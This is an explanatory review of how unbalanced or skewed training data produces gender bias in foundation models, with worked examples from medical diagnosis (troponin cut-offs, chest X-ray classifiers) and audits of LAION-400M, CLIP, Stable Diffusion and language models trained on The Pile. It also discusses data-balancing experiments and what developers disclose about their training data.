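# Gender bias in foundation models and the effects of unbalanced training data on health and justice

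## How unbalanced training data can produce gender gaps

Gender bias in an AI model is a systematic difference that the task does not justify, either in how the model treats women and men or in how often it makes mistakes about them. Any statistical model can be biased, but bias in a foundation model can spread further because developers train the model once on broad data, such as web text or an archive of medical images, and then adapt it to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are foundation models, and so are some newer systems for reading X-rays. If the original data contain few women, or describe women and men differently, every product built on the model may inherit the bias.

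Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers using a very large number of examples until it performs well on a general exercise, such as predicting the next word of a text or filling in a hidden patch of an image. These exercises need no human labels, so the datasets can grow too large for anyone to read through. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller dataset for one task, such as chest X-rays labeled with diagnoses. The model represents each input as a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar inputs tend to have similar embeddings. A hospital can train a small classifier on the embeddings from someone else's model, but it then also inherits any traces of the patient's sex that pre-training left in them.

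Sex is a biological classification, and gender is a social one. Medical datasets usually have a single field for sex, while tests of language models usually change a gendered word such as "woman" or "he". Researchers often use the two terms loosely, and the difference matters most when a disease depends on hormones or anatomy.

### Four sources of bias

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that "biased data", a common explanation for gender gaps, covers too many separate problems to help anyone fix them. They imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles in women than in men. She collects more photographs of women until the sexes are equal in number, and the detector improves on women. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects more records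 of women, but nothing changes, because his model learned from human assessors' scores, and the scores in the new records reflect the same prejudice as the old ones.

Women were under-represented in the smile detector's training data, making up a smaller share of the examples than of the people the detector was for. Training minimises the average error over the examples, so if women supply a tenth of them, mistakes about women carry a tenth of the weight. If the best rule for women differs from the best rule for men, the model learns a rule close to the men's. Having few examples of a group also makes the model's predictions about that group less certain. Even a perfectly drawn sample can contain few examples of a group, as Suresh and Guttag point out, since a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up only 5% of the data.

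Training data can also contain skewed associations, where women are present in ample numbers but appear too often or too rarely with particular words, diseases, roles or labels. Some skews arise by accident from how the data were collected. If most of the women in a dataset came from a specialist clinic and most of the men from routine check-ups, being female would predict illness in that dataset but not elsewhere. A poor sample can create spurious correlations of this kind, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), and they look much like the correlations left by historical inequality. Other skews accurately reflect the world. Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, for example, and better sampling cannot settle whether an image search for "CEO" should return women at that rate, because that is a question of values.

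Labels can also record past unequal treatment. Doctors misdiagnose women, or fail to diagnose them, more often than men when the condition shows itself through self-reported pain. A recorded diagnosis is then a less reliable indicator of disease in women than in men. Jones and Glocker (2025) measured the effect of such labels on models in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. In several sets of medical images, they relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy; in the comparisons by sex, that group was women. For each set, they trained ten disease models on the corrupted labels and ten on the original labels, then tested all of them on correct labels.

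The damage depended on how easily a model could tell the groups apart from the image alone. Jones and Glocker measured this with the AUROC, which for a disease model is the chance that it scores a random ill person above a random healthy one; here it is the chance of ranking a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Sex was almost fully readable from chest X-rays (0.98 and 0.99 in two collections) and only weakly from photographs of the retina (0.64). The reason this matters follows from the law of total probability:

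p(ill | image) = p(ill | image, woman) × p(woman | image) + p(ill | image, man) × p(man | image)

When sex is hard to predict from the image, the model has to blend the two rules, and the men's correct labels largely offset the women's wrong ones. Jones and Glocker found no significant loss of accuracy in any comparison where the AUROC for predicting group membership was below 0.9. If the image clearly shows sex, one of the two weights is close to zero and the model can learn a separate, faulty rule for women. As groups became easier to tell apart, the loss of accuracy became more concentrated in the mislabelled group.

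The remaining source is the model's input measurements, which may work less well for one sex. Jamalinia, Targher and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, trained separate models to detect fatty liver disease in women and in men from routine clinical data. They had more women than men in the training data (185 against 127), but the best model for women reached an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.793 for men. Jamalinia and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain the gap. They had no data on pregnancy history or hormone levels, and they approximated menopause as age 50 or older. The gap itself is uncertain, because the test set had only 79 women and 55 men and the margins of error of the two estimates overlap. But if the explanation is right, adding more women with the same incomplete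 records would not help much.

### One cut-off for two sexes

An invented example shows how much balancing the data can reduce a gender gap. Suppose a blood marker is higher in ill people than in healthy people, and higher in men than in women. Its mean is 10 in ill men, 6 in healthy men, 8 in ill women and 4 in healthy women. Within each of these four groups, its values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Half of each sex is ill. The model labels everyone above a single cut-off as ill.

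The model's false negative rate is the share of ill people it wrongly clears, and its false positive rate is the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. If t is the cut-off and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, the false negative rate is Φ(t − 10) for men and Φ(t − 8) for women, and the false positive rate is 1 − Φ(t − 6) for men and 1 − Φ(t − 4) for women.

The best cut-off for men alone is 8, halfway between the means for healthy and ill men, and the best for women alone is 6. If 90% of the data come from men, the single cut-off with the fewest total errors is near 7.8. This works well for men but misses almost half of ill women, whose mean is 8.

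| Cut-off | Ill women missed | Ill men missed | Healthy women flagged | Healthy men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 (data 90% male) | 42% | 1.4% | under 0.01% | 3.6% |
| 7 (balanced data) | 16% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 16% |
| 6 for women, 8 for men | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Balancing the data cuts the gap in missed disease from about 41 percentage points to about 16. Adding more women would move the cut-off further in their favour only if they outnumbered the men. The remaining gap comes from applying one cut-off to two groups in which the same number means different things, which Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias. Balancing also raises the rate of false alarms among healthy men from 3.6% to 16%. The overall error rate at a cut-off of 7 is 8% for each sex, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see no gap, although nearly all the mistakes about women are missed illnesses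 and nearly all the mistakes about men are false alarms.

Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, rebuilt published models for a widely used set of 583 patient records from India, 441 of men and 142 of women. They trained four standard kinds of model 100 times each. On the original data, the false negative rate was 21 percentage points higher for women than for men with the random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and 24 points higher with logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs). They then equalised the number of men and women by adding artificial records of women, interpolated from real ones. With the balanced data, the random forest's gap shrank to 13 points, but the gap for logistic regression grew to 29.

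The counts in the paper suggest one reason. In the original records, 65% of the women and 73% of the men had liver disease. In the balanced set, the shares were 31% and 54%, because most of the added women were healthy. Straw and Wu had equalised the number of women and men but widened the gap between their disease rates, and training on such data can make a model more likely to classify women as healthy. These were small models that used tables of blood values, very different from foundation models, but *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* reports the same pattern of errors for heart disease, with more missed disease in women and more false alarms in men. Experiments that vary the share of women in chest X-ray training data examine the same question in image models.

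A similar cut-off problem arises in medicine with troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. The usual limit is the 99th percentile among people without known heart conditions. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026) puts that percentile lower in women, and higher in men, than the limit for both sexes together. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) reports an analysis of a trial with 48,282 patients in ten Scottish hospitals. At randomly assigned times, the hospitals switched from an older test with one cut-off for everybody to a more sensitive test with cut-offs of 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men. The new test and cut-offs identified heart injury in 42% more women and 6% more men. Because the test and the cut-offs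 changed together, these increases cannot be attributed to the separate cut-offs alone.

Patients did not clearly benefit. Among women with heart injury, 18% had a further heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year before the change and 17% after it, and the adjusted comparison showed no significant improvement. Treatment also still differed by sex. Among patients with the type of heart attack usually caused by a ruptured plaque in an artery, 35% of women and 57% of men had a procedure to restore blood flow. A Swedish analysis of 12,489 patients, which *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* summarises, also found that separate cut-offs led to more diagnoses but had no major effect on outcomes. A lower false negative rate is useful, but how much it helps patients depends on how doctors treat them after diagnosis.

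### Measuring a gap

The invented marker also shows why researchers need more than one measure. Within each sex, the ill and the healthy are equally far apart, so the AUROC is 0.998 for both women and men. The AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, so it is just as high when the cut-off misses 42% of ill women. It measures how well a model ranks people, but a clinic making yes-or-no decisions needs the error rates at the cut-off it uses.

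A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual rates. If it gives a thousand people a 30% risk of disease, about 300 of them should have it. A model trained on balanced data without sex as an input would give anyone whose marker reads exactly 7 a 50% risk, which is correct on average for people with that reading. But the true risk is 98% for women with that reading and 2% for men. A model can therefore be well calibrated for the whole population but badly calibrated for women and men separately.

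Troponin readings raise a similar concern. *Sex Differences in the Prognostic Value of Circulating Biomarkers* reports that, among patients with acute chest pain, women above a cut-off shared by both sexes had 3.1 times the hazard of death, heart attack or admission for heart failure of women below it. For men, the hazard was 1.8 times as high above the cut-off as below it. These relative risks do not measure calibration directly, but they suggest that a score that adds the same amount for a raised reading in either sex could understate the danger to women.

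Researchers often use a gender-swap test on language models. They change only the stated sex or gender in an input, such as a vignette (a short written case, usually invented), and compare the outputs. If they repeat each version often enough to rule out random variation, any remaining difference must come from the changed words, so the test is useful for finding stereotyped diagnoses. But it doesn't measure accuracy. The single cut-off of 7.8 always passes because it ignores sex, while the pair of separate cut-offs fails for everyone whose marker lies between 6 and 8, even though it is by far the most accurate of the three rules for women.

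None of these measures identifies the cause of a gap. *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of language models on medical tasks. The studies most often examined race or ethnicity and gender. Most reported bias, but four found no significant bias. The reviewers attribute some of the bias to data and some to the design and training of particular models. In one study, Google's Gemini was more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4 to recommend strong opioids for the same cases. None of the 38 studies directly assessed bias that arises once a system is in use.

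### When a difference is not an error

Some diseases really are more common in one sex. Abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, is much more common in men, according to a review quoted in *Sex/gender reporting and analysis in Campbell and Cochrane systematic reviews*. A model that gave women and men the same average risk would overestimate the risk for women and underestimate it for men. Even with separate cut-offs for women and men, physicians in the Scottish troponin trial diagnosed the plaque-related type of heart attack in 9% of the women and 12% of the men.

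Such differences are hard to tell apart from the effects of unequal care. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) uses chest X-rays as an example. In a dataset, a higher proportion of men than women may be ill because of physiology, because of who came to the hospital, or because of past disparities in healthcare. Disease may look more advanced in one sex because doctors diagnosed it later in that sex. Hospitals may also have applied different labelling policies. Each of these leads an ordinary model to use information about sex, and a specialist has to examine the causes before anyone can say which to correct. Jones and Glocker point out more generally that opposite causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well. Every method for measuring or removing bias therefore depends on an assumption about which differences are fair, and that assumption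 cannot come from the dataset alone.

If a disease presents differently in women and men, it may not be equally predictable in both, and *No Fair Lunch* (2023) warns against treating a performance gap in isolation as a measure of algorithmic bias. The gap still matters to a woman whose illness the model misses, but the remedy may be a better test instead of a different algorithm.

A similar dispute concerns language models. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has leaned too far towards ignoring group membership. Compulsory military draft rules in the United States, for example, apply to men and not to women, so a model that treats the sexes alike on that question gives a wrong answer. Their set of 16,000 questions tests whether models draw such distinctions where they should, and their results on ten models indicate that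 existing methods for reducing bias may make matters worse. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests a milder problem, that models may be able to recognise the relevant difference but still fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Splitting the task, so that a model first identified any relevant difference and then decided, improved performance significantly across four benchmarks.

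### How differently doctors treat women and men

Medical models learn largely from records of human care, which is also the natural baseline for judging them. *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2026), a scoping review in *PLOS ONE*, covers 41 papers from 2018 to 2023 that compared the care of real patients by sex or gender. Of these papers, 26 were from the United States. Of the 38 that were retrospective case series, which use existing records, 33 reported a statistically significant difference in treatment. Among the 29 case series that adjusted for several other factors at once, 25 reported such a difference.

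The most common pattern was less intensive treatment for women. In two of the studies, women's adjusted odds of a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries were 0.69 and 0.60 times men's, and in another, their odds of a statin prescription were 0.68 times men's. But women with dementia had 1.71 times men's odds of receiving medication for it. Studies of delays in emergency stroke treatment and of 19 measures of diabetes care found no significant differences. In a Chilean study of waiting times for sixteen conditions, women waited longer for five, men waited longer for two, and the other nine showed no significant difference.

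Veenhuizen and O'Malley are cautious about what can be concluded. Nine of the case series did not adjust for several factors at once, and thirteen did not describe the patients' other illnesses. All of the record-based findings use the sex entered in the patient's file, so they provide no evidence about gender as distinct from sex. Few papers mentioned clinical guidelines that recommend treating women and men differently, so it is unclear how much of the variation was medically appropriate.

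A difference in treatment alone does not show which sex doctors treated wrongly, because fewer procedures for women may mean that women received too few, men received too many, or patients wanted different things. In one study of Parkinson's disease, women's odds of being referred for deep brain stimulation, which uses an implanted device, were about half those of men. Referred women and men had surgery at similar rates, and among patients who did not have it, women were more likely than men to have made that choice themselves.

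## Gender in web-scale training data and the models built on it

LAION-400M is a public list of about 400 million images on the web, each with its alt text, the short description that a web page attaches to a picture. Developers have used it and larger collections of the same kind to train foundation models, including versions of CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. Because the data and the models are open, researchers can count how often women and men appear with a word such as "sailor" and test whether a model links the word to the gender that appears with it more often.

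### From LAION-400M to CLIP and Stable Diffusion

Nobody could make this comparison across the whole dataset until the people in the pictures were labelled. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did this automatically in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They retrieved about 376 million of the image-text pairs and used an object detector to draw a box around each person. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender labels became unreliable below that size. About 200 million boxes in 108 million images remained.

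Three vision-language models then sorted a sample of 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". The researchers kept 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, trained a classifier on most of them and ran it over the whole dataset. The classifier matched 97% of the labels held back for testing, but those labels also came from the models. In a stronger test against two human annotators on 648 images, the classifier never confused women with men, although it sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when the annotators chose "unclear". The labels describe perceived gender in two categories, not how people identify themselves.

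About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, or roughly 55 men for every 45 women. In images whose alt text contained one of 63 crime-related words, men appeared 57% more often than their overall share would predict. The excess was 51% for people the classifier labelled as Black and 206% for people it labelled as Middle Eastern, though human annotators often disagreed about race. Among captions with a positive or negative tone, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% of those for women. A hate-speech detector gave higher scores to the captions of women's images, which is expected because it was designed to find hatred of women and immigrants.

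To find out how far such patterns carry over into models, Girrbach and colleagues used lists of words for social roles and traits. For each word, they took the images that had the word in their alt text and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured the bias of CLIP, which represents both pictures and words as embeddings, with this formula:

d(word) = (average similarity to images of women − average similarity to images of men) / standard deviation of the similarities

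A positive value means CLIP places the word closer to women. The measure for Stable Diffusion is the number of women in 100 usable pictures per word, generated from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor".

A straight line fitted to the dataset's shares predicted much of the variation in model bias. In the main comparison, which used 2,261 words, R² (the fraction of the variation that the line accounts for) ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 for CLIP, depending on which photographs represented women and men. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as the line accounting for 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

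R² reflects only differences between words, so it would not change if a model shifted every word towards men by the same amount. The models do seem to lean towards men. Words that appear about equally often with women and men tend to sit closer to men in CLIP, and Stable Diffusion generates mostly men for many roles that the dataset shows mostly with women. The fit was also much weaker for smaller sets of crime words and personality traits. More flexible curves raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so simple counts leave a substantial part of the bias unexplained.

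### Counting diseases in The Pile

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) had already tried a similar comparison with medical language. They used The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text that includes web pages, biomedical papers, books and computer code. The Pythia and Mamba families of language models were trained only on The Pile, so the researchers could compare these models with their training data.

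The researchers counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for three gender groups and six racial or ethnic groups, mostly using a window of 250 tokens (words or parts of words). They then measured the probability each model assigned to sentences of the form "asthma patients are usually women in America", averaged it over ten wordings, and ranked the groups for each disease. Comparable US figures on real disease rates existed for only 15 of the diseases.

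Male words were the most common gender words near 59 of the 89 diseases. The balance often differed from the real one, as five of the 15 diseases show:

| Disease | Male mentions per 100 female mentions in The Pile | Men's actual rate if women's is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 129 | 190 |
| Covid-19 | 167 | 104 |
| Mental illness | 114 | 67 |
| Asthma | 102 | 57 |
| Arthritis | 99 | 80 |

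Chen and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. With only two sexes to rank, a disease scores +1 if the model's order is right and −1 if it is wrong, so guessing would average about zero. Pythia and Mamba also averaged about zero against the real rates. Their gender rankings agreed better with the counts in The Pile, but this agreement weakened as the models got larger.

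The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on a different, unreleased mixture of text, departed further from the pattern. It ranked women first for all 15 diseases, whereas The Pile mentions men more often for 13 of them. Judged by the disease rates in the paper, The Pile has the sexes in the right order for 11 diseases and Llama 3 for six. A model can therefore err in the opposite direction from a well-known training corpus.

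The counts are rough because it was impractical to run software over the whole corpus to identify what each word referred to. A male word near "heart attack" may refer to the cardiologist, and "white" may describe blood cells. Assigning a probability to a sentence about typical patients is also very different from making a diagnosis.

*Cross-Care* tested models from 2024 or earlier, but one of its side findings has held up. Every tuned version of Llama 2 it tested in English favoured women more than the untuned model did. Gadhia (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in OLMo 3, a fully open family of language models. Gadhia asked the model from each training stage to write stories about invented people, given their occupation and education. Each successive tuning stage after pre-training raised the odds that the person would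 be a woman. The model overrepresented women relative to the United States workforce, except in heavily male-dominated occupations.

The direction of gender bias varies. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese language models, found that they overrepresented men in the clinical cases they generated. Men made up 79% of the hypertension patients generated by one model, Ernie, compared with 42% in national data.

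Other studies have compared a model's associations with its own training text and found frequent mismatches. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tested a model trained on hospital notes, using 98 real sentence templates and eight combinations of race and gender. Of the model's statistically significant associations, 65.6% contradicted the distributions in the notes, rising to 80% for Black patients. In speech translation, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found that models had picked up the general masculine skew of their training data but did not closely follow the pattern for individual terms. Word counts in a corpus therefore do not reliably predict how a model will treat a particular disease or job.

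### Changing the data and training again

Even a close match between counts and model bias would not prove that the counts caused the bias. Large samples of the web resemble one another, so a model's bias can correlate with counts from a dataset it wasn't trained on. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection, yet its bias fits the counts in LAION-400M about as well as CLIP's does. A model can also learn a link indirectly. If men often appear with machines, and pilots often appear in cockpits full of instruments, a model may associate pilots with men even if the data contain equal numbers of male and female pilots. The labelling could also add to the correlation, because Girrbach and colleagues built their gender classifier from SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, and the classifier may make mistakes similar to CLIP's.

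A stronger test is to change the data, keep everything else the same and train again. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, did this at Google DeepMind with more than 150 CLIP models, each trained on a billion image-text pairs from the company's WebLI dataset. They distinguished between representation bias, a tendency to favour one gender when the picture gives no evidence of either, and association bias, a link between a gender and an occupation. Their method gives each training example a weight q and looks for weights that satisfy two conditions:

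average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

Here s is 1 if the example contains a woman and 0 otherwise, π is the desired share of women, and y is 1 if the example contains a given occupation. The first condition sets the share of women in the data as a whole, and the second sets the same share among examples of that occupation, so that gender no longer predicts the occupation. The researchers then sampled examples according to the weights, which removed about 10% of the data. In a second version, they also removed the association between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases.

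Balancing reduced both representation bias and association bias. Adding the related objects further reduced the preference for one gender in unrelated pictures, but weakened the improvement for occupations, probably because the method could not satisfy so many conditions at once. Using more unbalanced data did little to reduce representation bias, and training longer on it made association bias worse.

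Representation bias also depended on when the model was trained on balanced data. The last data used had the most influence, even if they made up only the final 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came early or late. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model on balanced data may therefore correct its default gender but leave much of the link between women and nursing in place.

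On average, the balanced models were better at classifying images but worse at retrieval, which means finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. The balancing had removed many examples with people in them. Standard classification tests contain few people, while more than 40% of the examples in COCO, a common retrieval test, involve them. This cost disappeared when Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used SigLIP and first filtered out pairs in which the text did not fit the image:

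| Test of the SigLIP model | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gender gap for any occupation, FairFace photos | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Same, UTKFace photos | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Same, MIAP photos | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| Objects classified correctly, ImageNet | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Right caption among the top five, COCO | 86.0% | 87.1% |

To measure the gender gap, the model was given one picture of a man and one of a woman and had to choose which had a given job. A gap of 38.8 points means that, for the most lopsided occupation, it chose one gender about 69% of the time. After balancing, it still did so about 65% of the time. The experiment is evidence that the data helps cause the gap, but most of the measured gap remained after the counted associations were removed, and the researchers conclude that balancing alone is not enough.

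Google DeepMind later used the same filters in a released model. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports representation bias of 7.3%, down from 35.5% in an older model of the same size. The older model chose "man" over "woman" for random objects about 85% of the time, while the new one was within about seven points of an even split. But the new model also had different training objectives and more multilingual data, so the filters may not explain the whole drop. The main fairness results do not cover occupations, where balancing had helped least.

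Retraining a language model at full scale is so expensive that researchers have turned to small substitutes. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained compact models on about 100 million words, in which male terms were twice as common as female ones. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender swapped, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. As a control, they instead added the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences. The swapped sentences clearly reduced bias, while the duplicates reduced it only slightly, so most of the reduction must have come from the gender balance.

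Deleting toxic and hateful sentences, about 3% of the corpus, also reduced bias significantly, and by more than deleting an equal number of harmless sentences did. The controls are good, but the tests combine several kinds of stereotype into one score, and Trhlik and colleagues advise confirming any promising method on larger models.

Gender bias can also change when the data stay the same, because developers' training choices can strengthen or weaken the data's effect. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares models trained on identical text either to fill in missing words or to predict the next one. The models that filled in missing words used gender-neutral pronouns much more often. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) found that demographic bias in opioid prescribing varied, often unpredictably, with both the training corpus and the model's architecture.

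### Biased output as training data

Many people worry that biased models will make future models worse. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) lists this feedback loop among four mechanisms it finds wherever AI makes decisions about people. The institute's summary describes the loop but includes no test of it.

For the loop to increase bias, a model has to exaggerate the skew in its data, and enough of its output has to end up in the next training set. Suppose women appear in 30% of a dataset's pictures of some job, but in only 10% of the pictures a model generates for it. If generated pictures make up a fifth of the next dataset and women still appear in 30% of the rest, their overall share falls to 26%. If the model had generated women 30% of the time, their share would have stayed the same, and if it had generated them half the time, their share would have risen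 to 34%.

There is some evidence that models exaggerate gender imbalances in their training data. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion makes lopsided gender shares more extreme, and its tendency to draw men in roles that the dataset illustrates with women would also reduce the number of women in later training data. But the OLMo 3 stories would shift many occupations towards women, so recycling text from that model could reduce a shortage of women in some jobs and create new stereotypes in others.

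Trhlik and colleagues also ran the most direct experiment on recycled text. They had Llama 3.3 rewrite toxic sentences in milder language and trained on the result. This reduced bias slightly, but much less than deleting the sentences did. They suggest that the rewriting may have introduced Llama's own biases, but they did not test this explanation. In another experiment, a language model rewrote the corpus by randomly swapping references to race and gender, which reduced bias more than adding simple gender-swapped copies did. Training on a model's output can therefore reduce bias if developers design the output for that purpose.

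Models already influence the training of their successors less visibly, by selecting the data. To train the smallest SigLIP 2 models, Tschannen and colleagues used a larger model to help score and select examples. Any gender bias in the larger model could affect the selection, but they did not measure this separately. None of these studies tracks gender bias through successive generations of released models. There are good grounds to think that biased output can enter training data, but the claim that it makes each generation more biased than the last is still a conjecture.

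### What developers disclose

Outsiders cannot repeat the LAION-400M audit on the training data of most commercial models. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024), a forerunner of *Cross-Care*, noted that developers rarely disclose this data. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), which tested some of the most widely used commercial language models, reports that their training data and tuning procedures are still undisclosed and may change over time. European rules on publishing summaries of training data may reveal more about sources, but a list of sources would not show how many women and men appear in the data.

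Developers who describe their training data may still not report its gender balance. The SigLIP 2 paper names its dataset, WebLI, and gives its size (10 billion images and 12 billion alt texts), the number of languages (109) and the proportion of English pages used in training. It says the developers filtered the data to reduce gender bias but gives no figures for women and men before or after filtering. According to Girrbach and colleagues, Google DeepMind researchers had labelled gender and occupation in a billion WebLI examples for *CLIP the Bias* but did not release the labels.

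Researchers can run independent counts on open datasets, and the datasets' creators sometimes publish a partial analysis. *The Pile* (2021) reported the adjectives and adverbs most associated with each demographic group and the average sentiment of the text around mentions of that group. A hospital or court can test a closed model's outputs for gender bias, but it cannot check how much of any bias comes from the training data.

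## Changing the share of women in chest X-ray training data

Several large public chest X-ray datasets record each patient's sex, so researchers can train the same kind of model on sets of equal size with different shares of women and compare the results. This is the most direct test of whether under-representation worsens diagnosis. The first large experiment found a clear effect, but later ones found that some gaps remained even with balanced data and that in some cases the share of women hardly mattered.

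### From no women to only women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained DenseNet-121, an image network, to recognise 14 chest conditions. Their main dataset, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, and men account for 56.5% of the images. The researchers built training sets in which women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images, and repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits. The pools of male and female images contained the same number of cases of each disease, so replacing men with women did not change the amount of disease in the training data.

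Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even when one sex supplied 25% of the images, the average AUROC for that sex across all the diseases was significantly lower than with balanced data. The paper reports this loss in plots and significance tests without giving its average size, so it is better evidence that the loss exists than that it is large enough to matter to patients. Two other network designs showed the same tendency, as did a second dataset, CheXpert, which has 224,316 images and is about 60% male.

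Larrazabal and colleagues also found no significant difference, for either sex, between training on a balanced set and training on that sex alone. The total number of images was fixed, so balancing an all-female set meant replacing half the women with men, yet this did not measurably harm the model's performance on women. Raising women's share from 25% to 50% improved that performance, but raising it further did not. The researchers suggest that a more varied training set helps a model generalise. They use the word "gender" because the dataset's documentation does, but note that "sex" may be more accurate, since X-rays show anatomy.

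An ordinary model trained on mostly male data can perform better for men, as this experiment would suggest. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 analysis, reports an AUROC of 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women on CheXpert, and better results for men in every dataset it tested. But the analysis did not vary the share of women in the training data, so the male majority is only one possible explanation.

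### Gaps that balancing did not close

If imbalance were the only cause, models should always do better on the sex that supplied more of the training data. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested this on the same two collections. For each disease, they trained separate models on data that was 0%, 50% or 100% women, used ten random splits, and always tested on equal numbers of women and men.

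Weng and colleagues also used only one image per patient. Some patients in the NIH collection have as many as 184 images, so a few people can strongly influence both training and testing. Where possible, they chose an image labelled as showing the disease, because "no finding" labels are less reliable. Software had extracted the labels from written reports and could mistake a phrase such as "no change from previous" for a healthy result.

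Repeated images of the same patient can also make chance differences look real. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) shuffled race labels among patients so that the groups differed only by chance. When they treated each image as independent, 52% of their tests showed a significant difference in false positive rates. This fell to 5%, the rate expected by chance, when they kept each patient's images together.

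In Weng's experiment, the share of women in the training data affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but in most cases models did not consistently perform better on the majority sex. The clearest example was pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Models detected pneumothorax better in men on the NIH images, even when they had trained only on women, but better in women on CheXpert.

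Some researchers had suggested that breast tissue makes the lungs harder to see in women's X-rays. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping off the lower two fifths of every image. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. This is a crude test because cropping also removes part of the lungs. The reversal between the two collections is stronger evidence against an anatomical explanation, since women's anatomy should have much the same effect in both. When the researchers trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other, large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, regardless of which collection the models were trained on.

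Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found a likely cause in chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. Models gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with a drain, whether or not the patient had the condition. Drains were also unevenly distributed between the sexes:

| Patients with a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
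| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

A model that relies on drains will find a larger share of ill men than ill women in the NIH data, and will raise more false alarms about men than women in CheXpert. This fits the reversal Weng and colleagues observed. When Olesen and colleagues equalised the frequency of drains between women and men in the CheXpert test data, the sex gap was no longer significant. They think drains explain most of the gap, although some of the drain labels came from non-experts and differences in patients' other illnesses could also contribute.

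This shortcut is a problem for both sexes, because a patient with a drain usually already has a diagnosis. Adding more women to the training data would not remove it, since the model would also learn from their images to associate drains with pneumothorax. Olesen and colleagues found signs that heart monitor cables serve as a similar shortcut for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

The cut-off score above which a classifier reports disease can also create a gap between the sexes. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 117 simple classifiers on embeddings from nine publicly available image models and gave each classifier one cut-off for all patients. They found no significant sex difference in AUROC within each of four chest X-ray datasets. In a fifth dataset, 8 of 54 classifiers showed a significant difference, and seven of those eight were better at detecting an enlarged heart in women.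 False positive rates differed between the sexes much more often, in 93 of the 117 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, a large American collection, and in 55 on CheXpert. In 102 of the classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, the sex with fewer false positives had more missed disease.

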